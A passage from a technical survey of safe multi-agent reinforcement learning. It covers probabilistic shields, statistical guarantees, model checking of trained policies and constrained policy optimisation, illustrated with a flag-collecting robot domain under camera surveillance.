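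With at least 95% confidence, every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within the limit from the first training episode. This guarantee requires a simulator with the right probabilities for everything that affects safety, a finite model of these effects, and one of the two assumptions about transitions. It covers training but not the sampling, during which the simulated agent tries every action.

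A limit of 0.3 with 95% confidence means that the capture probability in later runs is at most 0.3 unless the collected data gave wrong intervals, which happens with a probability of at most 0.05. If the intervals are wrong, the capture probability could be anything up to 1. Averaged over all the data sets that the program might have collected, the limit therefore only guarantees a capture probability of at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335.

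The shield enforces one LTL safety formula with a probability threshold. One test formula requires that, with probability at least 0.99, an agent that enters a cell with a bomb reaches a medic within ten steps and is still with a medic one step later. A single agent's capture limit fits this format, but nested PCTL formulas do not.

The experiments used two versions each of the media-streaming, colour-bomb and Pacman tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state–action pair. The robust shields met the required safety probability throughout. A shield based only on the observed rates often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. In the slippery version of Pacman, the intervals at the smallest sample sizes were so wide that no robust shield existed.

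These tests support the proof only weakly, because each evaluation used 15 episodes. A policy with a risk of 0.1 would complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five. The sampling also requires a lot of simulation. The colour-bomb grid has only 225 states and five actions, but 20,000 samples for each state-action pair would take 22.5 million simulated steps.

### Shields from logged data

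Sometimes the designer has only a log of what earlier robots did, and no simulator. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to build an interval MDP from such a log. Its shield allows an action only if, in the worst case, the agent can still, with probability above 1 − θ, reach a target without entering an unsafe state.

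One method combines the shield with an algorithm that improves on the old policy that produced the log. When the log contains few examples of an action, the algorithm normally keeps the old policy's probability of choosing it. This is risky if the old policy was unsafe. The shielded version first removes the actions the shield forbids from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

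With confidence 1 − δ (90% in the experiments), every allowed action leaves the agent a way to reach the target safely with probability at least 1 − θ. This guarantee assumes that the designer knows which transitions exist and which states are unsafe, and that every state has at least one action that passes the test. The test does not account for risks already taken, so it does not bound the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues showed the same limitation for similar shields.

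A log also limits what the new policy can do. If the earlier robots always hid from the camera, the log has no data on direct crossings. The probability of being detected during a direct crossing could then be almost anything up to 1, so the shield would normally block such crossings.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four tasks and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most with small data sets. In a Pacman task with about 118,000 states, the average reward of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs. However, the evidence on safety is indirect because it comes from the rewards. Unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a negative average shows that a policy sometimes enters them, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too, because rewards from successful runs can outweigh the penalties.

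### Shields that adapt during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data while the agent trains. The designer has to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program works as follows:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from all the transitions observed so far.
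2. PRISM computes, for every action, the highest probability of staying safe for the next 100 steps.
3. The shield allows the actions for which this probability is at least 0.95. If a state has no such action, it allows those within 0.01 of the safest one.
4. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes, and the program then returns to step 1.

At first there are no data, so with a worst-case estimate almost every action looks unsafe and the shield mostly uses the fallback rule in step 3. This rule lets the agent keep acting but does not limit the risk.

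A purely cautious shield could stay in this state permanently. It blocks actions that it has no data on, so the agent never tries them and the estimates never improve. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in one step out of twenty and choose at random among all actions. This would mean about 50 unshielded actions in a flag-domain episode of 1,000 steps. When they restricted the random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent failed to find routes with higher rewards in two of the five test environments.

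The default estimator is faster but gives less statistical confidence. It starts from a wide interval and narrows it with each observation. Suppose it starts from [0.05, 0.95] for the camera and gives this prior the weight of at most ten observations. After 1,000 crossings with 150 detections, the upper end is (10 × 0.95 + 150) / 1,010 = 0.158. The return trip then passes with an estimated worst-case risk of 0.291, compared with 0.349 under Hoeffding's inequality. But if the true detection probability were 0.17, the trip would be unsafe and would still pass about 11% of the time.

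An alternative estimator uses PAC intervals. If the environment does not change, there is 90% confidence at any given update that every action meeting the threshold in step 3 leaves a way to stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. At that confidence level, the union bound gives no assurance that the estimates from ten updates were all right. If the designer raises the confidence of each update to 99%, the bound gives at least 90% confidence in all ten. No estimator can guarantee safety throughout training while some steps bypass the shield.

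The results, averaged over 100 repetitions, vary widely between environments. In one, an agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Without a shield, the final policy earned a reward of 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. A shield given the true probabilities reduced the unsafe episodes to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The adaptive shield reduced them to 3.9%, with a reward of 8.27. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk at every step. The unshielded agent took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, while the agent with the adaptive shield was never unsafe.

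The shield's lookahead has to be long enough to reveal the danger. On the risky road, a shield with a 75-step lookahead made no difference, and the final policy was still unsafe in 40.1% of episodes.

Caution about unknown actions can make an agent less safe. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent first found an imperfect route and used it often, so the estimate of that route's risk became precise. Safer routes with little data had wide intervals around their estimated risk, which made them look worse, so the shield kept the agent on the route it knew.

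### Shielding with a learned world model

All the methods so far, except RECREG's extension to deep learning, need a table of states. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) presents a method that works without one. Its agents play Atari games from the screen image, and the designer supplies only labels that mark states as safe or unsafe. A neural network called a world model learns to predict what will happen next.

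The PCTL requirement P≥0.9(□≤30 safe) means that the system must stay safe for the next 30 steps with a probability of at least 90%. Before each action, the program simulates 512 possible futures in the world model, using the policy that the agent is learning. If at least 99% of them are safe, which allows five failures, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, a separately trained backup policy takes over. The 99% threshold is stricter than the required 90% to leave a margin for error.

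A theorem states how many simulations such a check needs. If the true and learned probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε/n in every state, where n is the number of steps, then

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

simulations estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ. In the experiments, m was 512, ε was 0.09 and n was 30. The theorem then gives a confidence of only about 75% for each check, and only if the world model's error is at most 0.003 in every state. Nobody verified this accuracy for the Atari games. Even on a simple grid with four possible next states, the corresponding bound for counting transitions would require more than 11 million tries of each action in each state.

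In practice, the shield reduced violations in all five games, by very different amounts:

| Game | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

Each figure comes from a single training run of 10 million steps, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, because the agent learns the world model and the backup policy from scratch.

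*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) applied the approach to continuous environments. The 2023 shield uses simulations to check whether the agent would stay safe if it kept following its current policy. RECREG, which came later, uses them to check whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action. If a robot is heading for a watched doorway but can still turn round, the 2023 shield may intervene, while RECREG lets it take another step.

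### What several agents add

None of these methods was designed for several agents that learn separately. Treating the team as one decision-maker means estimating the outcome of every joint action. The abstract flag domain with eleven situations per agent has about 5.5 million pairs of a state and a joint option, so at 20,000 samples per pair, the program would need about 110 billion samples.

Knowledge of the domain can greatly reduce this number. If all robots look alike to the cameras and each detection depends only on the passage and how the robot crosses it, four passages and three ways of crossing leave only twelve probabilities to estimate. With Hoeffding's inequality and a joint confidence of 95%, estimating each to the accuracy at which the camera trip was first approved takes about 17,300 crossings, or 208,000 in total. But data from robots crossing alone cannot confirm that other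 robots don't affect detection. If a camera detects two robots more easily than one, the designer also needs data on joint crossings.

The other difficulty is that the agents keep changing their behavior. Suppose a camera catches robot 1 with probability 0.1 if it goes alone and 0.3 if robot 2 goes too. While robot 2 goes only 10% of the time, robot 1's risk is 0.12, and 10,000 observations would give a 95% interval of roughly [0.106, 0.134]. If robot 2 then learns to go 90% of the time, the risk rises to 0.28, far outside the interval. More data from the earlier period would only have narrowed the interval around the outdated value. Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume a static environment, and the PAC intervals of the other methods also require the probabilities to stay fixed during data collection.

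One remedy is to record what robot 2 did and estimate the two cases separately. These probabilities depend only on the camera, so they do not change as the robots learn. With 10,000 observations of each case, the intervals are about [0.086, 0.114] and [0.286, 0.314]. Robot 1 can then use a robust MDP in which its risk can be anything from 0.086 to 0.314. The guarantee covers anything robot 2 might learn, because the adversary in a robust MDP may change its choice at every step.

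The drawback is that robot 1 must plan for a risk of 0.314 even if robot 2 nearly always waits. To be less cautious, it would need a guarantee about robot 2's behavior, such as a contract, and a shield that combines this guarantee with uncertain probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave robust shielding for stochastic games to future work.

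## Checking the trained policies at test time

When training ends, the designer can keep the shield or remove it. The Imperial method removes it. El Mqirmi and colleagues reason that agents penalized −1 for every blocked action have learned which actions to avoid, so they can act without a central program that approves each move. But without the shield, nothing stops an agent that chooses a forbidden action, so the team's safety depends on what its neural networks have learned.

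Other shields must stay in place after training. One example is the 2025 budget shield. The MASA-Safe-RL library includes a version of it, described in MASA's *Probabilistic Shielding*. The shield corrects risky choices without penalizing them, so the agent may never learn to avoid them, but the shield's guarantee also covers use after training.

### The gap that the shield leaves

The preservation theorem applies to agents that follow the approved abstract policy. During training, the shield makes them follow it. After training, each agent takes the action to which its network assigns the highest value, and no theorem guarantees that this action will fit the policy.

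In principle, the penalties are strong enough to make agents prefer waiting to a blocked action. A blocked action has the same effect as waiting, except for a penalty of 1, so its true value is 1 lower. A network whose value estimates were all off by less than 0.5 would therefore never rank a blocked action above waiting. Nobody has shown that the Imperial networks are this accurate, and their training covers only a small part of the game. In 20,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, a team can visit at most 20 million of the 820 million states, or 2.4%. The trained team never reaches most of the others, but it will sometimes reach a state that was rare in training.

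El Mqirmi and colleagues suspect that this happened, because the trained team performed slightly worse than Storm had predicted. They suggest that once a camera had caught one agent, its teammates faced situations they had met too rarely to learn what the policy prescribed. In the test, agent 3 neither reached the goal nor got caught in about 7% of episodes. The bound on captures still holds if the agent only lingered in a hall, but the theorem no longer covers it if it went through a doorway that the policy did not prescribe. The published figures do not show which happened.

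### What 10,000 test episodes show

El Mqirmi and colleagues trained the team five times and ran each trained team for 10,000 episodes with the shield off. The table gives the average share of episodes with a capture:

| Captured | In the test | Storm's result on the safe game | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1184 | 0.297 | 0.3 |
| Agent 3 | 0.0523 | 0.176 | 0.3 |
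| All three | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

For 10,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided 95% margin of about 0.014. A team with agent 2's average rate therefore has a true risk of at most about 0.132, well below the limit of 0.3. The rate is close to 0.1165, the highest risk the approved policy could give agent 2 in the optimal game, where agents always hide, so agent 2 has apparently learned to hide at nearly every crossing.

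A designer deploys only one team, and an average over five can hide a bad one. For example, four teams with a capture rate of 0.10 and one with 0.50 would average 0.18. The standard deviation rules out such an outlier here. For agent 2 it was 0.0033, so no team can have had a capture rate above about 0.125. Identical teams would show a standard deviation of about 0.0032 by chance alone, so all five may have had the same risk.

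Agent 1's risk could still be above 0 even though there were no captures in 10,000 episodes. The 95% upper limit is about 0.0003, because an agent with that risk would have no captures in 10,000 episodes about 5% of the time. This limit is far below 0.15, but a risk of 0.0003 would mean about 300 captures in a million episodes.

The test provides much less information about rare situations. If the captures of agents 2 and 3 are independent, the cameras catch both in about 62 of 10,000 episodes. Even if agent 1 is never captured in those 62, its risk of capture in that situation could be as high as 0.047. The agents may not have learned the policy in this kind of situation. A designer can test this situation directly by starting extra episodes from the moment both teammates are out.

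A team can also meet the capture limits without following the approved policy. El Mqirmi and colleagues trained a comparison team without the abstraction or the shield, and the cameras caught its agents with probabilities of 0.1173, 0.0015 and 0.047. All three are within the limits, mainly because the agents did not try to collect all the flags. Yet agent 1 must have passed cameras, which the approved policy never lets it do.

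Another comparison team trained on the approved policy with penalties but no shield. Its average rates of 0, 0.1264 and 0.0529 were close to the shielded team's, but the standard deviation for agent 2 was 0.0258, about eight times what chance would produce. Training with the shield seems to have made the result more predictable.

A more informative test would leave the shield running as an observer that records forbidden actions without blocking them. Let d be the probability that the team takes at least one such action in an episode. Until that happens, the team behaves exactly as it would with the shield, so

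P(capture without the shield) ≤ P(capture with the shield) + d

If Storm's 0.297 is a valid upper bound for agent 2 with the shield, the limit is met as long as d is below 0.003. If 10,000 test episodes contained no forbidden actions, d would be at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The same count of forbidden actions would also extend Storm's other capture bounds to the team without a shield. El Mqirmi and colleagues do not report such a count for their trained teams.

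### Exact checking of a trained network

Once training is over and the networks no longer change, the team induces a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute its risks exactly. The obstacle is that a neural network does not come as a table of states and actions. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that connects Storm to standard reinforcement-learning software and builds the chain as follows:

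1. It gives the network the initial state and reads off the action.
2. It adds every state to which this action can lead, with its probability.
3. It does the same for each new state until no more appear.
4. It passes the finished chain to Storm, which evaluates the PCTL formula.

The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the architecture does not matter. The cost depends on how many states the policy can reach. Gross and colleagues ran these checks on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory:

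| Task | States in the full model | States under the policy | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds | Negligible |
| Atari game James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 226 seconds |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 minutes | 314 seconds |
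| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | Failed |

The taxi's policy reaches only 3% of the states. In the collision task, an agent has to avoid two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. Its policy can still reach all 100³ = 1,000,000 placements of the three objects, but it reduces the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. This was enough for Storm to check the task, whose full model did not fit into memory.

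The flag domain should be much easier to check if the cameras are the only source of chance. A trained team that makes at most six watched crossings in an episode has at most 2⁶ = 64 different runs, which together contain at most 64,000 states. In the 10 × 10 collision task, the tool needed about 3 milliseconds per state. At that speed, it would build the chain for the flag team in under four minutes, although the full game has 820 million states. The check would show whether agent 1's risk is really 0.

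The results also show where a policy is dangerous. In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The trained agent fell into the water with probability 0.18, and the check traced every fall to a single position.

An exact result is exact only for the model that was checked. COOL-MC can train an agent in one environment and check it on a separate model written in PRISM's language, and it assumes no formal relation between the two. The check therefore doesn't cover anything the model omits, such as a camera. In their May 2026 tutorial, Goodall and colleagues still list proofs of compliance for neural-network controllers in complex environments among the field's research questions.

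### Teams that take turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends the tool to teams. The state contains a variable for whose turn it is, and the tool passes each state to the network of the agent that moves next.

| Task | Full model | Chain under the trained policies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battle, complete | Out of memory | Unfinished | Over 24 hours |
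| Pokémon battle, last phase | 31.5 million states, out of memory | 6,720 states | 401 seconds |
| Bandit game, 25 agents | Out of memory | 50 states | 5 seconds |
| Bandit game, 100 agents | Out of memory | 100 states | 296 seconds |

In the bandit game, the agents take turns choosing between a safer and a riskier option. The chain for 100 agents has 100 states and 100 transitions, so the trained agents' play is deterministic. This result does not show that the method could handle 100 agents that affect each other's risks. The time per state rose from 0.1 seconds with 25 agents to 3 seconds with 100. In a more interactive task, three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid. Checking took 47 seconds and gave a collision probability of 0.36.

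The flag-domain agents move simultaneously, and a turn-based model can miss the resulting dangers. At the one-lane crossing, each robot's network might choose to go whenever the lane is empty. Robots that choose at the same moment both find it empty and collide. In the turn-based model, robot 1 enters, and robot 2 sees this and waits, so the computed collision probability is 0. A correct model would have to store robot 1's choice and withhold it from robot 2's network until both have chosen.

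Gross's method also replaces a randomized policy with its most probable actions. For example, an agent might cross between HallB and RoomB hidden with probability 0.6 and in direct view with probability 0.4. Its risk is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09 per crossing and 0.172 for a return trip. The method would treat the agent as always hiding and compute a return-trip risk of 0.0975, so the policy would wrongly pass agent 1's limit of 0.15. This problem affects PPO policies but not the deterministic Imperial ones. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning* presents a check for randomized policies and compares it with the most-probable-action method.

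### Statistical model checking

If the chain is too large to build, the designer can estimate the probability from sampled runs. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states or agents. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent runs estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs.

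The sampling-based checker in MASA's *Model Checking* draws a fixed number of runs and accepts the formula if the observed share of satisfying runs reaches the threshold. It adds no margin for sampling error. With 100 runs, an agent whose true risk is 0.35 would pass a limit of 0.3 about 17% of the time.

A sequential test saves episodes by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. A designer might use Abraham Wald's version to distinguish a capture risk of 0.3 or more from one of 0.25 or less. A score starts at 1. Every episode with a capture multiplies it by 0.25/0.3, and every episode without one multiplies it by 0.75/0.7. The team passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 1/20. The probability of wrongly passing a team is then at most 5%, as is the probability of wrongly failing one.

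With a risk of 0.1184, agent 2 would pass after about 77 episodes on average. If the true risk lies between 0.25 and 0.3, the test can take over 700 episodes on average, and either verdict is possible. The designer has to set the stopping rule before testing starts, because recomputing an ordinary 95% interval after every episode and stopping at the first favourable one raises the error rate above 5%.

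To show with 95% confidence that the risk of a rare failure is below one in a million, a designer needs about three million runs without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce this number by making the rare event more likely in the simulator and weighting each run to correct for the change. For example, if a camera detects a robot with probability 0.0001, the simulator can use 0.1 instead and give each run with a detection a weight of 0.001. The designer has to know the hazard and its probability, so the technique does not help to find an unknown mistake in a network.

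Formulas without a step limit are hard to check by sampling because every simulation has to stop. An agent with a capture risk of 0.0001 per step gets caught within 1,000 steps with probability 0.095. A test of that length would suggest that the agent meets a limit of 0.15, but if the agent runs forever, capture is certain. This problem does not arise if every run ends, as in the flag domain, or reaches a state from which the event is impossible.

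Checking nested probability operators requires many more simulations. To decide whether a run satisfies □ P≥0.6(□ ¬captured₁), the program has to estimate the inner probability in every state along the run. With 1,000 outer runs of 1,000 steps and 1,000 inner runs per state, this takes a billion inner runs. Errors also accumulate along each outer run. If each inner decision is independently wrong with probability 0.001, a run of 1,000 steps contains at least one wrong decision with probability 0.63. MASA's sampling-based checker does not support nested probability operators.

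### Software that checks less than its name suggests

MASA's published source code confirms that the library's "PCTL" monitor stores a probability limit but never uses it. This can mislead users of the library's probabilistic shield, because the sample code sets a limit of 0.01 twice, once for the monitor and once for the shield. If a user lowered only the monitor's limit, the shield would still use 0.01.

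The monitor can still be used in a proper check. It outputs 1 for a safe episode and 0 for an unsafe one, so its average output over many independent episodes estimates the probability that an episode is safe. The library's exact and sampling-based checkers are separate components.

MASA's *Step-wise Probabilistic Constraint* is also easy to misread. Its monitor limits the share of unsafe steps within an episode, so a policy can meet the limit even if every episode becomes unsafe. For example, if a camera catches agent 1 at step 900 of 1,000 in every episode and the label stays true, about 10% of the steps are unsafe, which meets a limit of 0.15. MASA's tutorial *Constraints Tour* runs the same actions under several constraints to show how much the resulting safety figures can differ.

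Goodall, Adalat and colleagues (2025) describe the *MASA-Safe-RL* library as being at a very early stage of development. Release 0.2.4 still carries this notice, so users should read the code of the version they have installed.

### What to check again after a change

A check applies to particular networks in a particular environment. For the Imperial method, different changes invalidate different parts of it:

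| Change | Check again | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| One agent trains further | The risks of the whole team | The abstract game and Storm's results |
| A new teammate joins | The risks of the whole team, and any shield that relied on the old teammate | The abstract game, if the new robot has the same options and detection risks |
| The cameras become more sensitive | Storm's results and the team's risks | The networks' choices, if the agents cannot perceive the change |
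| A new passage opens | Everything from the abstract game onwards | The formulas, if their labels cover the new hazards |
| A sensor fails | The networks' choices and the team's risks | The abstract game and Storm's results |

When one agent changes, the others need to be checked again even though their networks are the same. The new teammate may lead them into states they never reached with the old one, and their networks may respond badly there.

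If only the cameras change, the designer can keep the chain from an earlier exact check and replace the detection probabilities, without querying the networks again. For example, a route with two hidden crossings, at risks of 0.05 and 0.07, has a total risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.1165. If new cameras detect robots twice as often, the total rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.226.

COOL-MC can also test changes before they happen. Gross and colleagues checked how trained taxi policies would perform in cars with different fuel tanks. They also modelled a coarse fuel gauge that cannot distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. At these levels, the taxi may take any action that its policy would choose at one of them, and Storm computes the best and worst cases. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) reports a similar test of a medical policy. The test removes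 one patient feature at a time from the policy's input and recomputes the probability of survival.

Some signs of a bad check can be seen without repeating it. One is a report that gives capture rates but no goal rates, since idle agents also have low capture rates. Another is testing a team with the shield on when it will run without it. A designer may also have tried many networks and reported the one that passed. If 100 unsafe networks each have a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 0.994, so the chosen network needs new test episodes.

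A check that has never rejected a policy may be faulty, so the designer can also try it on one that should fail, such as a policy that always sends agent 2 on a return trip to RoomA in direct view. The risk of that trip is 0.3276, which is above the limit of 0.3, so if the policy passes, the labels, the model or the software contains an error.

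## Measuring what the constraint costs

A safety constraint can cost a team something in four ways:

- Safe policies may earn less than unsafe ones, however well the agents learn.
- The abstraction or the shield may forbid policies that the formula allows.
- The agents may learn more slowly than they would without the constraint, though they may also learn faster.
- Someone has to build the model, and a computer has to check it.

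A comparison of final rewards lumps the losses from safety, strictness and learning together and leaves out the work of building and checking.

### A toy frontier

Suppose an agent can choose between two routes. The safe route returns 4 and never fails. The risky route returns 10 on average, failures included, and fails with probability 0.2. If the agent takes the risky route with probability q, its expected return is 4 + 6q and its risk is 0.2q. A risk limit of b therefore allows q to be at most 5b, and the best return is

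4 + 30b, for b up to 0.2.

A limit above 0.2 has no effect, and the best return stays at 10. With b = 0.1, the best return is 7, which is 3 less than without the limit, and no better shield or learning algorithm can recover the difference. An agent that cannot randomize gets a return of only 4 under any limit below 0.2. *ProSh* contains a similar example, in which the best safe policy chooses two actions with equal probability to meet a cost limit of 0.5.

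The slope of 30 means that each extra 0.01 of permitted risk raises the return by 0.3. Many algorithms try to learn this slope as a penalty λ, which they subtract from the reward for every failure. They raise λ when the agent fails too often and lower it when the agent is well within the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as the price of violating the constraint.

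In the example, the risky route is worth 10 − 0.2λ after the penalty, so the agent prefers it when λ is below 30 and the safe route when λ is above 30. Under a limit of 0.1, an agent that always picks the better route keeps switching between the two. Its average risk over training can be 0.1, but at any moment its policy has a risk of either 0.2 or 0, and the designer deploys whichever policy the agent has when training stops.

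A shield that overestimates the risk makes the agent lose more. Suppose the designer has a record of the risky route in which 20% of runs failed, and uses the upper end of a 95% Hoeffding interval as the failure probability. Under a limit of 0.1, the results are:

| Recorded runs | Assumed failure probability | Best return under the shield | True risk | Loss from strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
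| 100 | 0.336 | 5.79 | 0.060 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.243 | 6.47 | 0.082 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.214 | 6.81 | 0.094 | 0.19 |

More data reduces the loss from strictness, but not the loss of 3 from the limit itself. Agents using the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

Imperfect learning widens the gap. If the agent with 1,000 recorded runs ends training with a return of 6.2, it has lost another 0.27. But an agent without a constraint can also learn badly, and if that agent ended with a return of 6, the constraint would seem to have raised the return by 0.2, although it lowered the best possible return by 3.

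### The Imperial comparison

El Mqirmi and colleagues also measured the rewards of the shielded team and two comparison teams, one trained on the same abstract policy without the shield and the other with plain independent deep Q-learning. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation of the total reward in brackets. It also includes Storm's prediction for the approved policy. Subtracting the goal rewards from the total reward gives the number of flags.

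| | With the shield | Same policy, no shield | Plain deep Q-learning | Storm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected reward | 7.70 (0.06) | 7.55 (0.07) | 5.33 (0.74) | 7.80 |
| All agents reach the goal | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0 | 0.839 |
| Agent 1 reaches the goal | 0.986 | 0.919 | 0.706 | 1 |
| Agent 2 reaches the goal | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0 | 0.884 |
| Agent 3 reaches the goal | 0.874 | 0.855 | 0.917 | 0.942 |
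| Flags collected | 4.97 | 4.94 | 3.70 | 4.98 |

The shielded team earned 0.10 less reward than Storm predicted. It collected almost exactly the predicted number of flags, so it fell short mainly because its agents reached the goal less often than predicted.

Training with the shield did not reduce the final reward. The shielded team earned 0.15 more than the team that trained on the same policy without the shield, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.25. The difference in the probability that all agents reach the goal could be due to chance. The advantage in reward may have little to do with blocking actions, because forbidden actions cut short 61% of the unshielded team's training episodes and so gave it less practice at the later parts of the task.

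The much larger gap to plain deep Q-learning arose because the plain team learned badly, not because safety constraints increase reward. A constraint can only remove policies, so it cannot raise the best achievable reward. The plain team's agent 2 did not reach the goal in any run, which is enough to explain why the whole team never did. Agent 1's average probability of 0.706 has a standard deviation of 0.353, which fits four runs at about 0.88 and one at 0.

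The other teams also had an abstract policy that set which rooms each agent should visit, and their agents received an extra reward of 1 for each option they completed. This reward probably mattered a lot because the discount factor was 0.95. At that rate, a flag 100 steps away counts for only 0.006 of its value, while the reward for an option that ends in 20 steps counts for 0.36. The plain team had no options to complete. It stayed within the capture limits largely because its agents did not try to collect all the flags, so its results do not show how much reward a competent team could earn by ignoring safety.

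The experiment therefore does not measure how much the safety limits reduce the reward. The approved policy earns 7.80 and the highest possible reward is 9, so it is at most 1.2 below the best possible policy. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because even hidden crossings carry some risk. A designer could measure the effect of the limits by computing the highest expected reward in the optimal game with and without them. Any remaining difference from 7.80 would come from the goal requirements, the pessimistic safe game and the search over only 1,000 policies.

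Agent 1 of the plain team gives an example of behavior that the formula allows but the safe game forbids. Its capture rate of 0.117 fits a hidden return trip to RoomA, which has a risk of 0.116, within the agent's limit of 0.15. The safe game forbids this trip because it models agents as crossing in direct view. But even with an exact abstraction, the goal requirement would have excluded the trip, because adding it to the approved policy would reduce the probability that all agents reach the goal to about 0.74, below the required 0.8.

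These results come from one domain, with five runs per team. El Mqirmi and colleagues report only final performance, so readers cannot tell whether the shield made learning faster. They describe their hardware, which included 256 gigabytes of memory, but not how long it took to build the abstract games, check the policies or train the agents.

### Methods that bound an expected cost

Other methods for constrained teams need neither a model nor a temporal formula. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, that later papers often use as baselines. In both, each agent has one or more costs, and the expected discounted total of each cost must stay within a limit.

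In the theoretical version, the agents update their policies one after another in random order. Each agent tries to increase the team's reward, taking into account the updates its teammates have already made. It must also stay close enough to its old policy to keep every agent's cost within its limit. The following inequality determines how close that is:

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν · D, with ν = 4γA / (1 − γ)²

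Here D is the sum of the changes in the agents' policies, each measured in the state where that policy has changed most. A is the largest difference that a single action can make to the expected cost. Gu and colleagues prove that if the agents start with a safe joint policy, the reward never falls and every policy meets the limits.

Agents that followed this procedure exactly would hardly learn anything. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. If the cost is 0.1 below its limit and the estimated change is 0, D can be at most 0.0000025. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could then change that probability by only about 0.001 in one update.

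MACPO therefore uses approximations. It measures the average change in policy over sampled states instead of the largest change over all states, and treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters. Because of these approximations, an update can break a limit, in which case a recovery step reduces the cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that these updates do not guarantee that every run meets the constraint. The original theorem does not either, because it limits only an average over runs.

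MAPPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty λ, as in the toy example. It takes a fixed number of gradient steps per update (five in the experiments), which may be too few to meet the limit early in training.

Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots whose body parts belong to different agents. In five runs per task, both quickly brought the cost close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while three unconstrained methods repeatedly broke the limits. No method earned more reward than HAPPO, which is unconstrained. But on the tasks with a four-legged "ant" robot, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than MAPPO, which is also unconstrained. The constraint therefore seems to reduce reward when the baseline is HAPPO but increase it when the baseline is MAPPO.

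Rankings also vary between studies. Gu and colleagues found that MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. In the *Co2PO* (2026) experiments, MAPPO-Lagrangian was overly cautious, and MACPO fell between it and the unconstrained methods.

Reward and cost can also depend on the amount of training. In one task of *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), MAPPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 439 and an average cost of 0.1 after one million interactions with the environment. After ten million, its reward was 1,580 and its average cost was 1.4. The early policy had a low cost because the robot was still moving slowly, much as idle agents in the flag domain have low capture rates.

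Because these methods do not list states, they can handle continuous movements and larger teams. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains 25 agents that send data packets through shared access points. The discounted number of each agent's transmissions must be at most 3.56, compared with 10 if it transmitted at every step. Agents use information only from nearby agents, so none needs to know the state of the whole network.

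In 16 runs, all the algorithms started over budget. The new algorithm got within budget first and earned the highest reward, ahead of MAPPO-Lagrangian and one other method. Its guarantee is weaker than that of the theoretical version of MACPO. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy comes close to a point where small changes no longer improve the penalized reward, up to an error from ignoring distant agents. They note that such a policy may still break the constraint, so the evidence that it stays within budget comes only from simulation.

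### Why an average cost is not a PCTL probability

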